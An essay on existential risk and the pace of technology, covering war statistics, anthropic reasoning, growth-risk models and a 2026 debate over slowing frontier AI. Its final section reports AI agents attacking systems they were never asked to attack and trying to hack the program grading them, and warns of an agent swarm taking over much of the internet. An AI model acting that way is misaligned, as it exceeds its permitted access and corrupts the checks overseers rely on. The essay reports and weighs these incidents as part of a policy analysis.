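Even the most cautious of these limits puts the chance of natural extinction at no more than 0.7 percent per century. The method covers natural causes that nobody has thought of yet, because our ancestors would have faced those too. Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Typically, at most about two in every million mammal species go extinct each year, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

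The method can't measure the risk from dangers that our ancestors didn't face. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, then even at the lower odds, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption. If either were five times too high, the risk at the lower odds would fall just below the most cautious limit but stay well above the probable limit of 1 in 87,000.

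The limit also applies only to extinction. Homo sapiens could survive a disaster that killed half the population and destroyed modern industry, and may have come through severe losses before. People have lived in cities for only a few thousand years, so the age of the species gives little reassurance that the gains of the last two centuries will last.

### Wars and heavy tails

Wars seem to offer a middle case, since people have fought them throughout recorded history. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years that killed more than 3,000 people each. The sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are common enough to dominate the total, unlike human height, where nobody is ten times taller than average. Wars that killed at least one million people came 34 years apart on average,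 and wars that killed at least ten million came 133 years apart, so raising the death threshold tenfold made wars only about four times as rare.

An average taken from such data is usually too low, because the worst possible cases are too rare to have happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for these missing cases by fitting a curve to the death tolls of the largest wars and capping the possible toll at the world's population. With deaths scaled to today's population, large conflicts average about 18 million deaths in the data and about 37 million after the correction.

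A long period without a major war is also weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Wars that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52 percent. If the rate had halved, the chance would be 72 percent, so sixty quiet years would barely favour the view that the danger has fallen. In a 2018 study of wars between states, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset estimated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

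Cirillo and Taleb sometimes claim more than their data support. In the 2015 paper, they correctly write that present data are "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change in violence. But in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a later paper for a Nobel symposium, they call the thesis of a long peace statistically invalid. Failing to detect a change in so few large wars is not evidence that nothing changed. Many of the ancient death tolls are also guesswork, although their estimate of the tail hardly changes when they drop or alter some of the data.

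### What Pinker claims about peace

Their main target was Steven Pinker's 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Taleb had already attacked the book in a short essay, and Pinker replied on his own website, according to Prosocial World's *Steven Pinker and his critics* (2012). Pinker's reply predates the 2015 paper but responds to much of its argument.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says that "the long peace" refers to the absence of war between great powers and between developed states since 1945. He calls it a fact about the past, "not a prognostication of the future". He had also written about the heavy tail of war deaths. Cirillo and Taleb use the phrase for a decline of war in general, as the economist Michael Spagat has pointed out, so the two sides are partly arguing about different claims.

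Pinker still thinks that luck is an unlikely explanation. He argues that wars between rich countries stopped entirely and that territorial conquest nearly disappeared. Conscription and military spending as a share of GDP also fell, and governments such as those of France and Germany no longer plan for war with each other. These changes are evidence about why such wars stopped, which a count of wars can't provide, and they make it quite believable that the risk really fell. Part of this evidence has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and annexed some of its territory. Pinker himself took up the question in *Is Russia’s war with Ukraine the end of the Long Peace?* (Boston Globe, 2022).

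He also concedes that the chance of war can fall while the worst imaginable war becomes more destructive, so it is meaningless to ask whether the world is "safer" overall. For example, if the yearly chance of a great war falls from 2 to 1 percent while its death toll rises from 50 million to 500 million, the expected number of deaths rises from one million a year to five million. Pinker rejects such calculations because nobody knows the inputs. That is a fair objection to any particular figure, but it also means that a decline in the number of wars can't show that the danger from war has declined.

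### Do survivors see a biased past?

Everyone who looks back on history belongs to a species that survived it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes past records misleadingly reassuring. In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like ours, an eruption would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9 percent, would have an eruption in their past, so the survivors' records would understate the true chance by a factor of 5.5.

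The distortion is larger for deadlier events, and it has no limit for an event that nobody could survive. Ćirković and colleagues apply this argument to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards that scientists judge mainly from traces on Earth. The distortion matters less where other evidence exists, as when astronomers search for asteroids directly.

Some people extend the argument to nuclear war and conclude that surviving the Cold War proves nothing. The forum post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes this view and rejects it. Even on the reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues, the extension mostly fails. If 500 of 1,000 planets had a nuclear war, and humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving one, 450 of those 500 would still have people on them. Survivors would then find a past war on 47 percent of inhabited planets, close to the true rate of 50 percent. Decades without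 nuclear war are therefore real, if limited, evidence that such a war is unlikely.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the distortion doesn't exist, because long survival is itself evidence that the risk is low. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods and find traces of exactly one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and they know that each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

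| | If the chance is 1 in 2 | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower risk, 281 to 1 |
| Finding exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | The higher risk, 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower risk, 72 to 1 |

With both pieces of evidence, the odds are 72 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, exactly what they would be if a coin had come up heads once in 11 tosses and no lives had depended on the result. To someone who looked only at the middle row, the record would seem to hide a large danger.

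The dispute is over whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas says they may, and imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. She could have discovered that humans had died out, so their survival is clearly evidence for her. A human who knows all the same facts has no reason to reach a different estimate of the risk. Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the Martian example is a strong argument for counting survival as evidence.

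Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly defend inferring a low natural risk of extinction from our long survival. If species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years, the few that learned to study their past would have done so quickly and would find a short history behind them. Our history is 200,000 years long. Only survivors can look back, but in the team's simplest model this selection effect raises the upper limit on natural risk by less than a factor of two. The effect becomes serious only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to develop. The team doubts this, because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa 100,000 years before they spread in Europe.

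### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. The urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" not to have drawn one, and he doesn't credit good judgement.

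Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard couldn't have warned other physicists without spreading the secret, and any student could eventually have worked it out. If one in 100 million of the world's 8.3 billion people were willing to destroy a city, there would be 83 such people.

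Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no authority can make countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and motives vary widely enough that a few people want destruction. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. By Cirillo and Taleb's uncertain figures, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period killed 19 percent of the people then alive, so devastation on this scale may have happened before.

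Governments and businesses, not just lone killers, could cause a catastrophe. A weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first could push two cautious governments into war. Millions of ordinary businesses could do the damage by adopting a profitable process with disastrous side effects.

Past inventions can't show that the urn contains no black balls. If people have drawn 1,000 important inventions at random and none was black, the same shortcut as before allows up to 0.3 percent of the balls to be black. At 0.3 percent, the chance of drawing a black ball in the next thousand would be 95 percent. The metaphor treats inventions as random draws, but people choose what to research, and whether an invention is black depends on which defences exist when it arrives. Bostrom allows for this by saying that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. He regards the hypothesis as an open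 question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Pinker's case against alarm

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that writers have exaggerated most existential threats. He takes nuclear war and climate change seriously and wants governments to reduce both dangers, but he is much more sceptical about runaway AI and engineered plagues. He argues that people can invent endless disaster stories, and that a long list of them feels like strong evidence even if each is far-fetched. He also argues that alarm can make people fatalistic and has led governments into disasters, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which its supporters justified by a nuclear threat that did not exist.

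Predictions of doom have a poor record. In his reply to Taleb, Pinker listed forecasts that terrorists would probably set off a nuclear weapon by 1990, 2000, 2005 or 2010. Those failures are fair evidence against the people who made the forecasts, but not about a technology that didn't exist at the time. The record also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

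He responds to scenarios like Bostrom's by arguing that very few people want mass destruction, and that those who do can seldom manage it alone. Building a terrible weapon has always taken skilled teams, and teams leak, quarrel and attract the police. Extinction would be harder still because, as the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to reach practically everyone in every environment where people live. His argument is a good explanation of why the world has been safe from small groups so far. Bostrom worries about inventions that would remove the need for a team, so the two disagree mainly about whether such inventions are coming.

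On AI, Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and that engineers test machines before relying on them. He wrote this before AI systems could carry out long tasks on their own, so he was judging the danger from much simpler machines.

Pinker bet $400 against the astronomer Martin Rees's prediction that bioterror or a laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. Covid killed more than a million people in 2020, but Rees wins only if the virus came from a laboratory, and nobody has established whether it did.

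## Does the record justify speeding up?

A record without catastrophe can't prove that catastrophe is unlikely, but people who want faster growth don't need that proof. They can argue that the gains are worth some added danger, or that faster growth makes the world safer. Economists have modeled both arguments, and the results depend on quantities that nobody can estimate from two centuries of data.

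### The case for speed

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, makes a careful argument for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). After a century, income is 2.7 times as high if it grows by 1 percent a year and 7.2 times as high if it grows by 2 percent. Cowen writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point slower each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were that year.

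Cowen also argues that well-being a century from now matters as much as well-being today. Discounting the future by 5 percent a year makes one death now equal to 131 deaths a hundred years from now, and he rejects such weightings. If future people count fully, a lasting rise in the growth rate is worth more than almost any one-off gain.

Cowen thinks countries should maximise the sustainable growth of what he calls Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household work and the environment to GDP, but not by violating basic human rights. Growth that endangered civilisation would not meet this standard.

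Cowen's arithmetic also assumes that policy can raise the growth rate permanently. In the ideas model, a one-time doubling of research effort raises productivity by only about 30 percent, whereas in Cowen's example a century of 2 percent growth leaves people 170 percent richer than a century of 1 percent growth.

Andreessen argues for speeding up because it would save lives. In his manifesto he lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". About 62 million people die each year. If a technology would halve that number, each year of delay would mean 31 million more deaths.

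The same arithmetic applies to the danger. Counting only people alive now, extinction would kill 8.3 billion, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen can fairly reply that nobody has shown that delay lowers the chance, and much of the disagreement about AI is over this point.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

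Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that halting technological progress is dangerous too. Suppose the weapons and pathogens people already have create a 0.2 percent chance of an existential catastrophe every year. If technology stopped advancing, the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be 14 percent, and it would keep falling towards zero after that. If the world could instead reach a safe state after 300 more years of progress at today's speed, it would have a 55 percent chance of getting there. At twice the speed, it would take 150 years and the chance would be 74 percent.

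They give two reasons why a more advanced world might be safer. New technology supplies defences, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Extra consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot, while staying alive to enjoy it matters more. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the equation from the earlier versions of the model:

yearly risk = m × C^ε / H^β

Here C is consumption, H is the amount of safety goods, such as vaccines or inspections, and m, ε and β are constants. If ε is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling both consumption and safety goods raises the risk by 15 percent. To keep the risk constant while consumption doubles, safety goods must increase 2.8-fold. In the model, people choose to spend that much once they are rich enough, so the risk rises at first and then falls. If ε is much larger than β, even heavy spending can't reduce the risk fast enough.

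New inventions can also be dangerous in themselves, as Bostrom's urn illustrates. A simplified calculation shows how this changes the result. Let s be the speed of progress compared with today, T the number of years the dangerous period would last at today's speed, a the yearly risk from existing technology and c × s² the yearly risk from making new inventions. The square means that rushing makes each invention riskier. The period lasts T/s years, so

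total risk = T × (a/s + c × s)

and the safest speed is √(a/c). With T at 300 years, a at 0.2 percent and c at 0.05 percent, the world's chance of getting through is 47 percent at today's speed, 55 percent at twice that speed and 47 percent again at four times. If c were as large as a, today's speed would be the safest. If haste added nothing to the danger of each invention, the total risk from inventing would be the same at any speed, and faster would always be better.

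Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that the speed with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high, which is a good reason not to assume that stagnation is safe. But a government can't tell from this whether to speed up, because nobody has measured a or c, and the world may already be moving too fast.

The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. Every country benefits when one of them prevents a pandemic, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others. Toby Ord notes in *The Precipice* (2020) that the body overseeing the global ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The world is several times richer than it was in 1972, when countries signed that ban, so wealth doesn't by itself make the world safer from pandemics.

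### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of the paper's two models, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to use AI before stopping for good, and keeps the income gained.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a parameter γ:

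u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where u is the well-being a person gets from a year with consumption c, and ū is the value of being alive at all. If γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on evidence about what people pay to avoid a risk of death. Society should stop using AI when

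value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right-hand side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer.

| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

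At γ = 1, a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. At γ = 2, it should stop within five years. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it should never start, whatever γ is, because the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6.

Stevenson and Wolfers found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, which fits γ = 1, but answers on a survey scale may not measure what people would risk their lives for. Economists commonly use values of γ between 1 and 3, which can imply policies ranging from reckless to very cautious.

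In the other model, society faces a single chance of extinction when it adopts AI, and AI may also make people live longer. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting in a calculation of this kind. The assumptions are that incomes would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, and people discount the future by 1 percent a year.

| What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
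|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 100% | 7% | 3% |
| Growth of 10 percent a year, and half the death rate | 59% | 29% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit. A year of life worth 6 now could never be worth more than 7, even with unlimited consumption, so wealth alone justifies little risk. Longer life adds whole years, each worth at least 6, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk than any amount of money would. This makes Andreessen's appeal to lives stronger than an appeal to income.

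These results count only people already alive, but extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later. Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future people count as much as present ones, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Few people fully accept his premises, but anyone who gives future generations substantial weight should accept much less risk than the table allows.

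Jones also treats the risk as fixed, so society can only take the gamble or refuse it. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, an extension of the model for a general audience, considers a pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions. If γ is 2 and AI halves the death rate, waiting one year loses about 0.6 percent of the value of the AI future. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points, not far from the 0.4 points that came from simply counting deaths.

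### If progress brings the end closer

Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that the benefit of speeding up progress depends on when human history ends. People who want to speed it up usually imagine that humanity would reach every future improvement a little earlier and then enjoy better conditions for the rest of its history.

Suppose humanity lasts another 100 years, a year of life today is worth 1, and this value grows by 2 percent a year. Now suppose a burst of progress lets everyone skip a year, so that next year's conditions arrive today. If humanity still ends on the same date, it loses a year worth 1 and gains a final year worth 7.2. If it also ends a year earlier, it loses the year worth 1 and gains nothing.

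An asteroid would arrive on the same date however fast technology advanced, but a catastrophe caused by an invention would come sooner if people reached that invention sooner. Ord concludes that we can't say whether speeding up everything is good, because we know too little about which kind of catastrophe is more likely to end humanity. He suggests trying to change what kind of progress we make.

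The argument is weaker over short periods. A child who survives malaria because a vaccine came ten years early gains most of a lifetime, whatever happens in the distant future. Ord adds up the value of all of human history, and today's gains are a small part of that total. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive can accept his reasoning and still want faster medical research.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell disagree with Ord less than it first seems, because their arguments concern different kinds of risk. They show that hurrying through a vulnerable stage saves lives if each year spent there adds to the danger, and the yearly chance of nuclear war is more like this case. Ord shows that if the danger comes from reaching a particular point, hurrying only brings it forward. This is more like Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

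### What else produced the gains

None of these models uses the historical record as evidence for speeding up. Incomes, technology, public health and regulation all grew together, so it is hard to credit the improvement to any one of them. Preston credited rising income with only a small part of the mid-century gain in life expectancy. Much of the rest came from programs that governments and aid agencies paid for, including the vaccination campaigns that ended smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980.

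The record also includes safety rules. In 1966, when Congress passed the first national law on vehicle safety, 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By 2019 the rate was 1.1. The government's road safety agency estimates that vehicle safety features, above all seat belts, saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Carmakers introduced some of these features before any law required them, so the rules did not save all of those lives. Even so, the falling death rate is not an argument for removing safety rules.

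The fall in poverty is better evidence for growth, since no country has ended extreme poverty without it. Poverty fell fastest in countries like China that were catching up, largely by adopting existing technology from elsewhere. This is a strong argument for faster growth in Madagascar or Nigeria, and such growth would create few new dangers. It only weakly supports faster invention in the richest countries, where growth has been steady, with no lasting acceleration to learn from. Faster invention might also help the poor, but past technologies have reached them slowly and unevenly.

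Accelerationists reply that rules also cause deaths, and nuclear power is their best example. The precautionary principle holds that innovators should show a technology is safe before using it. Andreessen writes that it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls that "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He wants America to build the thousand reactors he associates with President Nixon's 1973 goal of energy independence.

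The death tolls support much of his complaint. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Fukushima, Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity, and Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha found that coal plants and imported power replaced most of it. They estimate the cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mainly from air pollution deaths. In Japan, Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimate that higher electricity prices after the reactors shut down led people to heat their homes less, which probably killed more people than the accident did.

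Regulation is only part of why reactors became so expensive, however. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied five decades of American reactor construction and found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from things like supervising workers rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only some of that increase.

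Nuclear power is an example of regulators counting the deaths from a new technology and ignoring those from the old one. But its accidents were local and survivable, so engineers could learn from them, which would be impossible after a mistake that ended civilisation. Governments also restricted the technology's more dangerous use, in weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, along with alliances and treaties, probably helped limit the spread. On this reading, governments were too strict with power plants but right to be strict about bomb material.

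### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

Bostrom proposed this kind of selection as a general rule, called differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Governments and funders would slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people from natural hazards or from other inventions. Bostrom doubts that the world can give up a useful technology forever, but the order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal. Amateurs who become able to build new viruses will do far less damage if a vaccine that works against whole families of viruses already exists.

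Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a defensive version of techno-optimism in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), partly in response to Andreessen. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delay does serious harm. But he thinks that markets don't reliably favour technologies that protect over those that attack, so people have to choose which to develop. He calls his position d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wants more funding for air filters, indoor ultraviolet light that kills germs, secure software, sturdier infrastructure, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

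Part of the appeal is political. If defence is easy, a society can leave people alone, because a few malicious ones can't do much harm. But governments will want to watch everyone if attack is easy, and Bostrom himself considers extreme surveillance as one way to survive a black ball. Buterin wants to avoid having to choose between surveillance and catastrophe.

Governments have steered people toward safer technology before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and chemical firms developed substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators. But some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut them too. Choosing the safer technology requires knowing which one it is, and in this case learning that took decades.

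Funders also can't always support protective research without supporting dangerous research, because a small change can turn one into the other. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken an AI system designed to find new medicines and reversed one of its goals, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

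Another objection is that a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. Defensive technologies largely avoid this problem, because a country that builds better air filters loses nothing if its rivals don't. Slowing dangerous technologies usually requires an agreement and a way to check that countries are keeping it. General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because the same improvement in reasoning helps people develop both vaccines and weapons. In 2025 Buterin suggested a much more drastic measure, building the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

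### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which reports the letter, defines pacing as influencing when AI systems above a given level of ability come into existence.

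Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the hopes for medicine and growth from his earlier essay, then argues for slower progress to protect them. His first reason is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build the next ones. His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

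Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because AI systems were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models misbehave in ways that people can study, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could "greatly reduce" the risk. Jones's basic model does not allow for waiting to lower the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development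 "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits.

In modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company loses little ground. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026) uses the project's model to estimate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

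| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research, by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. That is much shorter than the year or two that he says would greatly reduce the risk. Waiting periods have so little effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. All these figures come from models of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

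The estimate of two to three days shows that the public lost very little from the six-week delay. It doesn't show that the delay was pointless, because its stated purpose was better security and alignment, and Anthropic could achieve both without postponing anyone's capabilities. If AI were going to halve deaths worldwide, putting that off by two and a half days would mean about 210,000 more deaths. The delay would be worth that if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 39,000.

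Outsiders can't easily check what the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would help with such doubts, and Anthropic has begun to do so.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of slowing down. "We don't need any new laws," he told a conference in September, within a few hours of Amodei speaking on the same stage (Stanciuc (2026), *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang calls safety an engineering problem and denies that it conflicts with speed. He argues that companies can manage the risks with good enough testing and can keep a product off the market until they know it is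 safe (정 (2026), *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). He also believes the market already disciplines companies that get this wrong.

Engineers did make cars and aircraft safer while also making them better, which supports Huang on this point. But his remedy covers products, and an AI model can do harm before it becomes a product. Amodei writes that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, and those happened during cybersecurity tests. Aircraft makers also worked under regulators who could ground an unsafe plane.

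Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier Huang had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. If the risk is zero, delay only does harm and Andreessen's arithmetic leaves nothing out. But nobody could know from the past record that the risk is zero, for the reasons that apply to Russell's chicken. Huang would need an argument about how AI systems work to come close to knowing it.

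The argument about China is harder to answer. In September President Trump phoned Huang during a public event and told the audience that China would be happiest if America slowed down out of fear (虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026)). Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States would risk losing it by slowing down alone for the year or two he wants. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, since Chinese developers learn from American models and could steal from them. That is plausible for a while, but the effect would weaken as Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

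Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if the negotiations failed. Amodei also wants talks with China but expects much more from careful work at home. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, and if Lifland is right, the two years Amodei hopes for would be a bad deal for China or anyone else.

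Some of the critics distrust everyone involved. The Chinese article about Trump's call argues that each executive's position serves a business interest, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and Nvidia earns more the faster AI companies build. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial races and concludes that the head of the company winning one should not set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) worries more about AI than Amodei does, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing and that its safety standards remain "woefully inadequate". Motives can't show whether an argument is right, but they are a good reason to want someone other than the companies to set the pace.

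People who want AI sooner can still support a slowdown. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, defends slowing down with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives that view some support. The Fukushima accident in Japan led Germany to shut down reactors that were working safely, and a disaster caused by one careless AI company could likewise lead governments to restrict every AI company.
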